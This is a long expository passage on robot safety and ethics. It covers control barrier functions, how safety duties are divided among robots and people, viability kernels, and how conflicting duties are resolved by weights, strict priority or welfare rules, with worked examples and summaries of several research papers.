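In a warehouse with drones, forklifts and people, a machine's duties depend on its type and its load. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) presents OntoCBF, a system that derives these duties from an *ontology*, a formal catalogue of classes and the relations between them. The ontology might state that a light drone is a drone, that drones are aerial, and that aerial robots keep 1 m from people. A program then concludes that a light drone keeps 1 m from people, even if nobody thought of light drones when writing the rules. A robot carrying a hazardous load must keep the load 2 m from people from the moment it picks the load up.

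The class also sets the weights. Each class $C$ has a braking capability $\beta_C$, and for two robots $a$ and $b$

$$w_a = \frac{\beta_a}{\beta_a + \beta_b}, \qquad w_b = \frac{\beta_b}{\beta_a + \beta_b}.$$

These shares are proportional to ability, so capabilities of 2 and 1 give the values of 1.6 and 0.8 in the corridor. When a robot meets a person, the robot carries the whole duty, and the person has a claim against it but owes it nothing. The robot must also allow for the person accelerating towards it at up to $\bar a_h$, so the pair's braking capability is only $\beta_a - \bar a_h$.

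A lemma shows when a robot can meet a single duty of this kind. If $\beta_a$ is no higher than the braking the robot can produce, then some input satisfies the inequality whenever the margin is not negative and the gap exceeds the minimum. This holds because the required braking in those states never exceeds the pair's combined capability, so neither robot's share exceeds its own capability.

If $\beta_a$ is too high, the robot can wrong a person even when its margin is positive. Suppose a heavy drone can accelerate or brake at only 1 m/s² in each direction, but the filter assumes 2 m/s². The drone is flying at 1 m/s towards a person 1.5 m away, who starts to walk towards it, accelerating at 0.5 m/s². The filter calculates a relative braking of 1.5 m/s², which would stop the approach within 0.33 m, less than the half metre available. The actual relative braking is only 0.5 m/s², so stopping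 would take 1 m. The drone cannot dodge either, since one second later it is at most 0.9 m from the person, whichever way it steers.

In OntoCBF, a new class inherits its parent's duties, but it can reuse the parent's capability only if it can produce every motion that the parent can. A heavy drone therefore has the same duties as drones in general but can't be assumed to have their braking ability.

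Dividing the duty pair by pair can fail with three robots, even if their assumed capabilities are correct. Suppose each can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s², and one stands still in the narrow corridor while two others approach from either side at 0.6 m/s, each 0.62 m away. If the approaching robot brakes and the middle one backs away, both at full power, each pair needs only 0.09 m to stop the approach and has 0.12 m before the gap falls below 0.5 m. Each pairwise duty is therefore reasonable on its own, but the middle robot cannot back away in both directions at once. The outer two need 0.18 m each to stop by braking alone, which leaves them 0.88 m apart, so the middle robot ends up within 0.44 m of at least one of them.

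Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues tested OntoCBF in a simulated warehouse with eight robots and four people who ignored them, and in a larger one with 32 robots. In 100 runs of each scenario, they compared it with a filter that relied on hand-written tables for the original types of robot and load:

| Scenario | Runs with a violation, hand-written tables | Runs with a violation, OntoCBF |
|---|---|---|
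| Original team | 20% | 22% |
| New types of robot | 89% | 20% |
| New type of hazardous load | 99% | 22% |
| New combinations of robot and load | 100% | 40% |
| Original types, 32 robots | 67% | 70% |

The catalogue clearly helps when something new arrives, but it doesn't reduce violations on a crowded floor. All 466 violations that the team traced began within a second of a conflict, a moment when a robot could meet each of its duties separately but not all of them together. Most intrusions were shallow, with a median depth of 10 to 17 per cent of the required distance. A more cautious version of the hand-written tables, which treated every unlisted robot and load like the most restricted one listed, had fewer violations than OntoCBF in every scenario, but it made only 65 per cent as many deliveries when there were new types of robot.

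In more than half of the violations, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began. Many of these might not breach the agent-relative duty from the corridor, which forbids a robot only from closing the gap itself. The figures measure how often people lacked the specified space, not how often a robot wronged them.

### Learning the shares from drivers

No catalogue lists who gives way in every merge and junction, but drivers mostly manage to sort it out. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, tried to learn the shares from recordings of traffic in Boston. They start from equal shares and add an adjustment $\gamma_i$ to each agent's duty. In the corridor this would be

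$$a_1 \ge 1.2 + \gamma_1, \qquad a_2 \ge 1.2 + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \ge 0,$$

and adjustments of 0.4 and −0.4 give the shares by ability. Because the adjustments cannot add up to less than zero, the data can move the duty from one driver to another but cannot reduce the total. A neural network predicts the adjustment from the cars' positions and speeds and an image of the road.

The learned shares look sensible. They give a car behind a larger duty than the car in front, and they require a car waiting at a junction to keep out of the way of one that is crossing. In 120 simulated scenarios, the learned shares led to a safety violation rate of 0.83 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for equal shares. If these percentages count scenarios, the difference is one scenario against three, which is very weak evidence. A controller that assumed worst-case behaviour from every other agent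 also scored 0.83 per cent, but it covered 6 per cent less distance and spent almost three times as long off the road.

Recordings show what drivers do, which may differ from what they owe. Cosner and colleagues say that a recording does not reveal whether a driver slowed down because they wanted to or because they had to, and so their method chooses the largest duties consistent with what the drivers did. In the exact version of the problem, every recorded driver must count as having done their share, so a share can be no larger than what the least careful driver in that situation supplied. If three drivers in the same position brake at 2, 1.5 and 0.5 m/s², the duty is at most 0.5 m/s². If everyone happens to be courteous, the method counts the courtesy as a duty. The version the researchers trained penalises inconsistencies between the duties and the recorded behaviour instead of forbidding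 them, which reduces both effects without removing them.

Measuring responsibility by sacrifice has a different flaw. In an example from *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024), two cars swap lanes, and the red car's responsibility rises after it overtakes, because it is now trying to change lanes and the blue car is in its way. By this measure, a driver who badly wants to cut in but cannot bears heavy responsibility. The paper's model was also trained on recordings in which two cars start level and sometimes one passes first, sometimes the other. It learned equal shares for every situation because the contradictory examples cancelled out, not because it had learned a norm of fairness.

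The objection is weaker where the duty depends partly on convention. No car has an inherent right to go first in a merge, but once drivers expect a certain order, someone who ignores it endangers people who relied on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise describe reasonable care as changing with social norms. Recordings are good evidence of such expectations, and of how much braking a car can count on from the driver next to it, but poor evidence of what people may demand regardless of custom. If most drivers in a city fail to stop at crossings, a model trained on them would assign much of the duty to pedestrians, even though pedestrians have as strong a claim as ever not to be run over. Cosner and colleagues assumed that there were no pedestrians, so their results do not apply to this case.

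It therefore seems reasonable to let data choose among divisions that are already fair enough, such as the range from 1.4 to 2 in the corridor, and to set the limits of that range in some other way. Leung and colleagues suggest showing people recorded situations and asking whether a manoeuvre was acceptable and what the driver should have done instead. Their answers would still be opinions, but they would address how people should drive.

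Using a share learned from data to assign blame is also dangerous. Cosner and colleagues apply their learned share to a crash in which one car turns onto a road in front of another. They find the turning car irresponsible but hold the other "ultimately culpable" because it kept accelerating, though they acknowledge that this is one of many possible interpretations. Under that interpretation, the verdict on one driver depends partly on how other drivers in Boston behaved.

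Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, avoid the objection by predicting whether a driver is likely to yield, without claiming that the driver has a duty to. Their system bases the prediction on the driver's recent behaviour and relaxes the safety check accordingly. In 15 recorded encounters at a roundabout, all of them safe, a worst-case check raised the alarm every time and theirs only four times. But if cars go whenever the system predicts that someone will give way, people will learn to give way to them, and a model trained on the new recordings will assign those people a larger share of the yielding.

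## When the duties cannot all be kept

In some situations, operators cannot keep a duty however they divide it, or can keep it only by breaking another. A robot's safety filter then reports that its optimization program has no solution. The filter gives the same message whatever the cause, but the cause determines whether anyone faces a dilemma and who should answer for the breach.

### Three kinds of infeasibility

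Suppose the corridor robot has stopped in a fire doorway and cannot reverse. The people behind the door have a claim to the exit, so the robot must advance 1 m to clear the doorway. Someone asleep in a chair 1.2 m in front of it has a claim to half a metre of space, so it may advance only 0.7 m. No position satisfies both claims, so the sets for the two duties do not overlap and the moral set $M$ is empty.

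In another building, the manager has told the robot to always move at 0.2 m/s or faster so that it never blocks the corridor. If a person is standing still 3 m away, the robot can follow this rule and stay at least half a metre from them for only 12.5 seconds. Starting further away only delays the breach, so the viability kernel of $M$ is empty even though $M$ contains many states, as it was for the fishery with room for only 55 tonnes.

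The robot at 1 m and 2 m/s is in a third position. Its duties are compatible and the kernel is large, but the robot has already left the kernel.

| What a check finds | Example | What helps | Who usually answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state respects every duty | the fire door | a waiver, or a ranking of the claims | whoever brought the situation about, perhaps nobody |
| Such states exist, but none can last | the minimum speed | different rules or a different machine | the designer |
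| Lasting states exist, but the robot is outside them | 1 m away at 2 m/s | limiting the breach, then repair | whoever let the robot leave the kernel |

Only the fire door case closely resembles a moral dilemma, and even there someone can ask why the robot stopped in a doorway. If the designer includes the sleeper's position in the state, both claims can be satisfied in other states, and the fire door is another case of a robot outside its kernel. The classification therefore depends on what the designer treats as fixed. A filter can also fail to find a solution when nothing is wrong, for example if it requires a stopped robot to brake harder.

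*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses logic to make almost the same distinctions. The agent has a set of values, each written as a temporal logic formula. It faces a *moral conflict* if no plan satisfies all of them from its starting state. The conflict is *physical* if this is true from every starting state, and *logical* if it would be true even if the agent's actions had different effects.

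The test considers only finite plans, however, so "always" means "until the plan ends". When the robot is 1 m away and approaching at 2 m/s, any plan that ends within a quarter of a second satisfies "always stay half a metre away", so the test finds no conflict. The designer has to add a requirement that every plan end in a state the robot can maintain, such as standing still. Grandi and colleagues also prove that the test is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

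### Weights and strict priority at the fire door

Let $y$ be the distance the robot advances. It intrudes on the sleeper's space by $a$ metres and leaves $b$ metres of the doorway blocked:

$$a = \max(0,\; y - 0.7), \qquad b = \max(0,\; 1 - y).$$

Anywhere between 0.7 and 1 m, the two shortfalls add up to 0.3 m. The usual way to share them out is to minimise $w_a a^2 + w_b b^2$, which gives

$$a = 0.3\,\frac{w_b}{w_a + w_b}, \qquad b = 0.3\,\frac{w_a}{w_a + w_b}.$$

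| Rule | Intrusion | Doorway blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| 9 to 1 for the sleeper | 0.03 m | 0.27 m |
| Strict priority for the sleeper | 0 | 0.3 m |
| Strict priority for the door | 0.3 m | 0 |

With a weight of 9 to 1, the sleeper bears a tenth of any shortfall. If the robot had to advance 1.5 m to clear the doorway, the intrusion would grow from 3 cm to 8 cm, although nothing about the sleeper had changed. The weighting therefore protects the sleeper less as other people's demand for the space grows, whereas a right in Nozick's sense doesn't shrink with demand.

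Using squared penalties also assumes that a partial remedy has value. If the people behind the door include a patient whose bed needs the whole doorway, leaving 0.27 m blocked is as bad as leaving all of it blocked. Under either weighted rule, the robot then breaches both claims, because it comes too close to the sleeper and the bed still cannot get through. Either strict rule would breach only one.

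The drawback of strict priority is that the lower claim gets nothing whenever it conflicts with the higher one. If the sleeper comes first, the robot leaves the doorway blocked during a fire to spare one person slight discomfort, even if thirty people are behind the door. Reversing the order fixes that case, but then the robot crowds the sleeper even when nobody needs the exit. The order has to depend on whether there is a fire, so the designer must again write exceptions into the rules.

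The same choice arose early in automated driving. In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes linked it to moral philosophy by expressing duties as constraints on a car's controller and concern for consequences as costs. Suppose a car is behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line. If the rule against crossing the line is a constraint, the car waits until somebody tows the van away. If the rule is a cost, the car goes round when the road is clear, as most human drivers would. A cost suits this rule because the line is there to protect people and sometimes there is nobody to protect, but it suits a pedestrian's claim not to be hit much less well.

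### When a penalty is as good as a constraint

If the robot minimises $w_a a + w_b b$, without the squares, it stops at exactly 0.7 m whenever $w_a$ is larger than $w_b$, even if the ratio is only 1.01 to 1. With a squared penalty, the first millimetre of intrusion adds almost nothing, so allowing some intrusion always lowers the total, however large the weight.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove something similar for controllers that maximise a reward over time. The controller pays a fixed penalty $p$ if the system ever enters a failure set. Rewards are bounded, and later ones count for less, on a time scale $\tau$. Suppose that a system outside the viability kernel always fails within a time $T_f$. Then there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller keeps the system safe from any state in the kernel, and does its task as well as any safe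 controller could. In the special case where the worst state in the kernel is worth nothing, and the system can earn at most $R$ per second outside it, a penalty is large enough if it exceeds

$$p^* = R\,\tau\left(e^{T_f/\tau} - 1\right).$$

With $R = 1$ and $\tau = 10$ seconds, $p^*$ is about 1.05 if failure takes up to one second, 17 if it takes up to ten, and 1,474 if it takes up to fifty. The system receives its reward before the penalty, and discounting reduces the penalty's weight more the later it comes. Penalties are therefore least practical when the breach comes long after the act that caused it, as with the overfished stock.

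Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about $T_f$ does not hold in many standard models, where a doomed system can take arbitrarily long to fail. They think this is usually a flaw in the models, since real machines fail sooner.

The theorem does not apply to the fire door case, because it compares breaking a constraint with keeping it, and the robot in the doorway cannot keep both constraints. However large the penalties on the two claims, the result depends only on which is larger. A fixed penalty also works poorly once the system has left the kernel. It encourages the controller to delay the breach but not to make it milder, since brushing against someone incurs the same penalty as running into them at full speed.

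Penalties also fail when the designer permits a small risk of breach. In an example from the same article, an agent can stay put and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. The permitted risk lets it take the reward one time in ten. The best policy is to take the reward every time if the penalty is below 10, and never to take it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy scores the same, including the one that always fails, so no penalty makes taking the reward one time in ten the uniquely best policy.

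### Shields built from reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, deal with conflict by ranking reasons instead of weighing shortfalls. Their agent carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out in time. The agent has two *default rules*, which hold unless something defeats them:

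$$\delta_1:\ \text{person on the bridge} \to \text{wait}, \qquad \delta_2:\ \text{person drowning} \to \text{rescue}.$$

At each step, the agent finds the rules whose conditions hold. For each rule, it lists the moves with which it could begin to fulfil the duty. If a group of rules has no such move in common, the group is a *conflict set*, and the agent records that it cannot fulfil all those duties together. The agent then drops any rule that a higher-ranked rule contradicts. The moves that fit the remaining duties make up the *moral shield*, and the agent may choose only among them.

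Suppose someone is drowning on the far side of the bridge and someone else is standing on it. The rescue rule, $\delta_2$, requires the agent to step onto the bridge, which is the only move the waiting rule, $\delta_1$, forbids, so the two conflict. If $\delta_2$ ranks higher, the agent goes to the rescue. If neither ranks higher, it picks one at random. Suppose it picks waiting. A "moral judge", which can be a person or another program, tells it that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning, and from then on it ranks $\delta_2$ above $\delta_1$.

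A random choice can be fair between people with equal claims, but here the agent chooses at random because nobody has told it which duty matters more, and it chooses again at every step. If the conflict lasted five steps and nobody corrected the agent, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of heading for the drowning person every time.

The test for conflict checks only the next move, so an agent that passes it at every step can still create its own dilemmas. Suppose that separate rules require the agent to rescue two people. If it goes east first, it can reach both in time, but if it goes north, it can reach either one but not both. Going north is a first step towards rescuing either person, so it is on both lists and the shield permits it. If north is also the quicker way to deliver the parcel, the agent may well go north, and then it must let someone drown whom it could have saved. The agent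 was in the kernel for the two duties together, and the shield permitted it to leave.

Baum and colleagues leave testing to future work. A later thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, presents a prototype that learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them. The thesis calls an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning "arguably" an example of sound reasoning. Nozick's side constraints forbid this. Even someone who cares only about results might object, because the push leaves two people in the water. The agent could be taught the opposite ranking just as easily, so whether it respects negative rights depends entirely on the judge who gives the feedback.

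### Setting a duty aside

Grandi and colleagues let an agent in a moral conflict temporarily set aside some of its values until it can satisfy the rest. They call the result a *contraction*, and it is minimal if the agent could not restore any of those values and still satisfy all the values it holds. Minimality alone is a poor guide. If an agent values not killing humans and not leaving the door open, but can satisfy only one of these, keeping either is minimal. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort values into ranks and compare plans on the top rank first, moving to the next rank only if the plans tie.

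Grandi and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay. Away from the theatre, each plan satisfies three of these four formulas, so counting them does not decide between the plans. The robot's "degree of morality" determines where its goals rank among its values. If the goals come last, it asks politely. If they come between the two values, as Grandi and colleagues suggest for an urgent delivery, it uses the horn, but never near the theatre.

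The name is misleading, because a robot that sounds its horn to get blood to a bleeding patient isn't being less moral. The patient has a claim to the blood, and that claim should have its own place in the ranking. Otherwise the same setting would let a robot annoy people to deliver the post faster.

A behaviour tree organises a robot's tasks into branches and ranks its objectives by priority. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, use that ranking to resolve conflicts between barrier functions. Each barrier condition permits a set of inputs. Starting with the highest-priority objective, the controller intersects these sets one by one and stops before the intersection becomes empty. For example, if staying in the safe area comes first and staying at the charger comes second, the controller drops the second objective when the charger is outside the safe area.

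Ögren and Sprague want to include as many sets as possible, but their formula drops every objective below the first conflict, even those compatible with the objectives it keeps. If the robot's third objective were to keep quiet, it would give that up along with the charger. A better rule would skip the conflicting objective and continue down the list.

Dropping a duty also loses any part of it the robot could still have fulfilled. Suppose the robot in the doorway sets its speed $u$ directly. The sleeper's barrier requires $u \le 0.7 - y$, and a barrier for clearing the door requires, say, $u \ge 0.5\,(1 - y)$. At first the robot can satisfy both by moving at between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s. At $y = 0.4$ only 0.3 m/s satisfies both, and beyond that point no speed does. The controller then drops the duty to clear the door. Unless the planner commands motion for another reason, the robot stops with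 0.6 m of the doorway blocked, although it could go 0.3 m further without violating the sleeper's claim. Ögren and Sprague use their rule mainly for conditions that already hold, so this example goes beyond its intended use.

Contraction fails in the same way. When the agent sets aside the value "the doorway is clear", it has no reason to prefer a doorway blocked by 0.3 m to one blocked completely. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their language is less suited to values an agent can satisfy by degrees. A designer can avoid the problem by minimising the shortfall of each duty in order of rank, which gives the table's answer of no intrusion and a doorway blocked by 0.3 m.

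### What happens in simulation

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five ways of deciding when a robot may depart from its orders. In the test scenario, a rescue vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid has orders to fetch one of five people. Anyone it has not reached after 45 units of time is lost. The vehicle can carry two people at once and may notice others within five cells. A norm forbids it to enter the grid's hazardous areas.

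The *amoral* agent only follows orders. The *utilitarian* agent stops for another person whenever that raises its score. The *deontic* agent follows orders but avoids hazards. The *utilitarian-deontic* agent stops for others and avoids hazards. The *dutiful* agent also does both, but it stops for someone only after checking that it could still reach the assigned person in time, and it makes at most one such stop.

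Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios. These are the results when crossing a hazard breaks the norm but costs no extra time:

| Agent | Stops for others | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Assigned person rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 51% |
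| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81% |

The dutiful agent's extra check is a viability test of whether the assignment would still be achievable after the detour. It raised the share of assigned people rescued from 51 to 81 per cent and the average number of people rescued from 1.36 to 1.54. Much of the apparent conflict between helping others and keeping a promise was therefore avoidable, and arose because the utilitarian-deontic agent repeatedly left the kernel of its own assignment without checking.

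The figures are weaker evidence against utilitarianism. The utilitarian agent scores a detour only up to when it picks up the extra person, so its calculation leaves out the later death of the assigned person. A utilitarian agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission would probably do better by its own standard.

The comparison also shows how many rescues are lost when avoiding hazards takes strict priority. The amoral agent reached every assigned person, while the deontic agent failed to rescue nearly one in five because it would not enter a hazard. In this version of the simulation, crossing a hazard hurts nobody and takes no longer, so it is hard to see whose claim could justify those losses. If the norm only protects the vehicle, it should rank below a person's life, just as a limit that protects a gearbox should. When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues added five units of time for crossing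 each hazardous cell, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 73 per cent, and avoiding hazards became the better way to fulfil the assignment too.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn to follow a ranking of norms, using 98 small worlds based on the trolley problem. In one of them, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track where it kills three, or push one bystander into its path, which kills that person but saves the five. If "do no personal harm" ranks above "minimise deaths", the best choice is to switch, because that avoids pushing anyone and kills fewer people than doing nothing.

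Their score is a weighted sum designed to imitate strict priority. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would get 20,200. At the fire door, weights of 200 to 1 would leave an intrusion of 1.5 mm, which is close enough to strict priority for most purposes. But such lopsided weights make the scores hard to read, because outcomes that differ in lives lost can score almost the same. Switching the trolley scores 0.997, and letting five people die scores 0.995.

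Rosen and colleagues report average scores for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. The best agent in all 14 learned from a reward that included a penalty for violating the norms. In one scenario, where agents could also sacrifice themselves, this agent scored 0.996, while an agent that learned from the task reward alone scored 0.192. An agent that moved at random scored 0.955 there, perhaps because it seldom broke the norms with the largest weights. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method for learning under constraints, did worse than the random agent in 13 of the 14 combinations. Constrained policy optimisation, another such method, beat the random agent in 12.

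The penalty probably worked better than the constraint partly because it uses the same weights as the score, so the best agent trained on something very close to the test. Another reason may be that somebody dies in a trolley problem whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot meet a cost limit that is set too low. The results show that penalties can teach an agent a ranking that somebody else has chosen. They do not help with norms of equal force, which Rosen and colleagues say their strict ordering cannot represent.

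### Maximising welfare instead

A designer can avoid ranking claims altogether by choosing whatever outcome is best for everyone taken together. In Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Welfarist Control Design*, each person $i$ has a cost $J_i(x)$ for each outcome $x$, and society needs a ranking of outcomes that satisfies three axioms:

- *Pareto*: if everyone has a lower cost under $x$ than under $y$, then $x$ ranks higher.
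- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on people's costs under $x$ and $y$.
- *Continuity*: if $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ for a series of costs that approach some limit, it also does so at the limit.

If there are at least three outcomes, any ranking that satisfies the axioms amounts to minimising a continuous function $C(J_1(x), \dots, J_n(x))$. An optional fourth axiom, *anonymity*, requires the ranking to stay the same if two people swap their costs.

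The axioms exclude some popular measures of fairness, such as the Gini index of inequality. If two people's costs are 1 and 2 under one outcome and 3 and 3 under another, the second scores better on the Gini index, even though both people are worse off.

The approach works well for problems such as deciding whose solar power to turn away when the grid is full. Suppose one house can supply 10 kW and another 4 kW, but the line can carry only 8 kW. A rule that minimises the total loss doesn't determine how to divide it between the houses. A rule that minimises the largest loss cuts each house by 3 kW, so they supply 7 kW and 1 kW. "Proportional fairness", which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the amounts supplied, gives each house 4 kW. Neither household has a prior claim to a particular amount, so the calculation doesn't override any right. Since such decisions recur, a controller can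 also compensate a household tomorrow for what it lost today.

At the fire door, two choices of $C$ that both satisfy all four axioms give opposite welfarist answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm is sounding, the blocked doorway imposes a cost of 0.5 on each of twenty people, and an intrusion would impose a cost of 3 on the sleeper. Suppose also that partly clearing the doorway would help no one. If $C$ is the sum of the costs, the robot should clear the door, because 3 is less than 10. If $C$ is the largest individual cost, the robot should stay where it is, because 3 is more than 0.5.

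The axioms exclude strict priority for the sleeper. Suppose that clearing the door imposes a loss of $\varepsilon$ on the sleeper and none on the others, while staying imposes no loss on the sleeper and a loss of 1 on the others. If the sleeper has strict priority, staying ranks higher for every positive $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the sleeper is indifferent, so the others' losses decide the ranking and clearing the door ranks higher. This reversal violates continuity. A designer who accepts the axioms has therefore ruled out giving anyone's interests absolute precedence over anyone else's.

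The two approaches also differ on whether the robot owes anything afterwards. A designer who ranks claims and puts the door first still holds that the robot wronged the sleeper, or at least owes them an apology. A welfarist holds that the robot chose the best outcome and has nothing to put right, unless an apology would itself make someone better off.

The strongest objection to the welfarist answer is that it ranks outcomes by people's costs alone. One person may be uncomfortable because a robot rolled up to them uninvited, and another equally uncomfortable because they walked up to a parked robot. If their costs are the same, the ranking treats the two cases alike, although only the first person has a complaint. Hall and colleagues allow outcomes to include whole trajectories, so people could assign a higher cost to being wronged. But enough small benefits to other people can then outweigh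 that cost, so the right can again be traded away.

The best objection to strict priority uses the Pareto axiom. If the sleeper also needs the fire door, a robot that stays half a metre away to respect their claim leaves everyone trapped and worse off, including the sleeper. The designer can reply that the sleeper would surely waive the claim if they were awake, as with the friend on the subway platform. That reply is convincing for the sleeper, but it does not help when the person whose space the robot must enter has another way out and refuses to waive their claim.

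In that case the robot should probably still clear the door, because escaping from a fire matters far more than half a metre of space. A ranking that puts claims to life above claims to space gives this result without specifying how much space a life is worth. It also keeps the robot from entering someone's half metre just because twenty other people are in a hurry. A ranking of kinds gives no answer when two claims are of the same kind, such as when two people each need the robot to hold a different fire door open. Comparing harms or numbers of people seems much more reasonable in such cases.

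## Uncertain people and sensors, and the risk a right allows

An invariance proof depends on its model of the robot, as in the wet-floor example, and also on its model of the people around it. Engineers can reduce this dependence by requiring the controller to keep the system in the set whatever happens within a stated range, but a wide range can leave the robot almost unable to move. They can also accept a small chance that the system leaves the set, but then somebody has to decide how much risk a right allows.

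### Keeping the set whatever happens

A *robust* version of invariance adds a disturbance $w$ to the dynamics, which stands for everything the controller does not choose, and a range $W$ of values it may take. The robust viability kernel is

$$\mathrm{Viab}_W(C) = \{x : \text{some rule for choosing } u \text{ gives } x(t) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and every } w(\cdot) \text{ in } W\}.$$

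The lake committee's guaranteed kernel was a robust kernel, with the members' beliefs as the range. In *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2018) computed robust kernels for a 2013 outbreak of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, in Cali, Colombia. The city had to keep the infected share of the population below 0.001 per cent for 60 days, and could spray insecticide to raise the mosquitoes' death rate from 3.3 to 5 per cent a day. The infection rates could change every day within a range. A starting state that is safe for a wide range is also safe for a narrower one within it, so the kernel can only shrink as the range grows. In Cali, the kernel was highly sensitive to how much the rates could vary.

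The fish stock shows how restrictive a robust test can be. With growth of exactly 20 per cent a year, a harvest of 10 tonnes is sustainable from a stock of 60. If growth can be anything from 10 to 30 per cent, the users have to allow for an endless run of 10 per cent years, and the edge of the kernel rises to 110 tonnes, the solution of $x = 1.1(x - 10)$. A stock of 100 tonnes, twice the floor, then fails the test. Yet it cannot fall below the floor until the nineteenth year, and then only if growth is 10 per cent in all nineteen years. If growth each year is either 10 or 30 per cent, with equal and independent chances, the probability of such a run is about one in half a million. A stock of 60 tonnes falls below the floor if the first two years are bad, which has a probability of one in four. Both stocks fail the robust test, although the stock of 60 tonnes is in far more danger.

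In the corridor, the main disturbance is the person. The kernel formula gives these distances for a robot moving at 1 m/s, and these speed limits for a robot 1.5 m away:

| Fastest approach the designer allows for | Gap needed at 1 m/s | Top speed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.75 m | 2.0 m/s |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 1.25 m | 1.2 m/s |
| Sprinting at 7 m/s | 4.25 m | 0.3 m/s |

A robot that allows for sprinters has to slow to 0.14 m/s before it comes within a metre of anyone, so it can hardly work among people. But leaving sprinters out is hard to justify. Someone running from a fire does nothing wrong, so the designer's only reason to exclude them is that they are rare.

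### Promising a slightly larger set

A designer can also promise less. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call a set $S$ *input-to-state safe* if disturbances of size at most $\delta$ can push the system out of it only by a limited amount. Formally, the larger set

$$S_\delta = \{x : h(x) + \kappa(\delta) \ge 0\}$$

must be forward invariant, where $\kappa$ is zero at zero and increases with $\delta$. Without disturbances, the two sets are the same.

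Their example is the system $\dot x = -x + x^2 u$, which should keep $x$ at or below 2. With $u = 0$ the state decays towards zero, so doing nothing is safe. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input, a state that starts at 2 grows without limit within about 0.7 seconds. The controller $u = -x^2$ prevents this and guarantees that $x$ stays below $2 + \delta^2/4$ for a disturbance of size $\delta$, which gives 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. This bound is cautious, because a disturbance of 1 does not push the state past 2, and a disturbance of 5 pushes it only to about 2.13, where the bound is 8.25.

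Suppose the corridor robot can reverse and sets its speed directly, but its wheels may carry it forward up to 0.1 m/s faster than the controller commands. The limit $u \le d - 0.5$ then guarantees a gap of only 0.4 m, because at that distance the controller commands 0.1 m/s backwards and the largest error cancels it. The person can lose 10 cm of the distance they are owed, although an engineer may call this graceful degradation. The designer can aim for 0.6 m instead, so that the larger set, which allows for the error, still respects the person's claim to 0.5 m. To do this, the designer must know how large the error can be.

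Errors in what the robot measures cause a further problem, because the filter then solves its program for the wrong state. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, strengthen the barrier condition to

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h) + \gamma_1 y + \gamma_2 y^2,$$

where $y$ measures how strongly the input affects $h$. Suppose first that the error is in the input and has size $\delta$. If $\delta$ is at most $\gamma_1$, the system keeps the original set. If $\delta$ is larger and $\alpha(h) = h$, the margin can fall below zero by at most

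$$\frac{(\delta - \gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}.$$

Earlier methods used only one of the two terms. With $\gamma_2$ alone, the state is guaranteed to stay only in the larger set, even for tiny errors, and with $\gamma_1$ alone there is no guarantee once the error passes the threshold. To cover sensor errors, Nanayakkara and colleagues treat a wrong measurement as a cause of a wrong input. The size of the input error depends on how sharply the controller reacts to small changes in the state, and the guarantee no longer holds for very large measurement errors.

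For the robot that sets its speed directly, $y$ is always 1. With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0.05$, the condition becomes $u \le d - 0.6$, so in this simple case the new terms only add a 10 cm buffer. The person keeps their half metre if the sensor overestimates the gap by up to 10 cm, but only 0.4 m if it overestimates by 20 cm.

An engineer can build this controller without knowing how large the errors are, which an earlier method for measurement errors did not allow. The engineer needs their size only to work out which guarantee applies, but the guarantee is the important part for somebody with a claim to half a metre. The result that every barrier function also satisfies the stronger condition holds only if the inputs are unlimited, so a robot with ordinary brakes may not be able to meet that condition.

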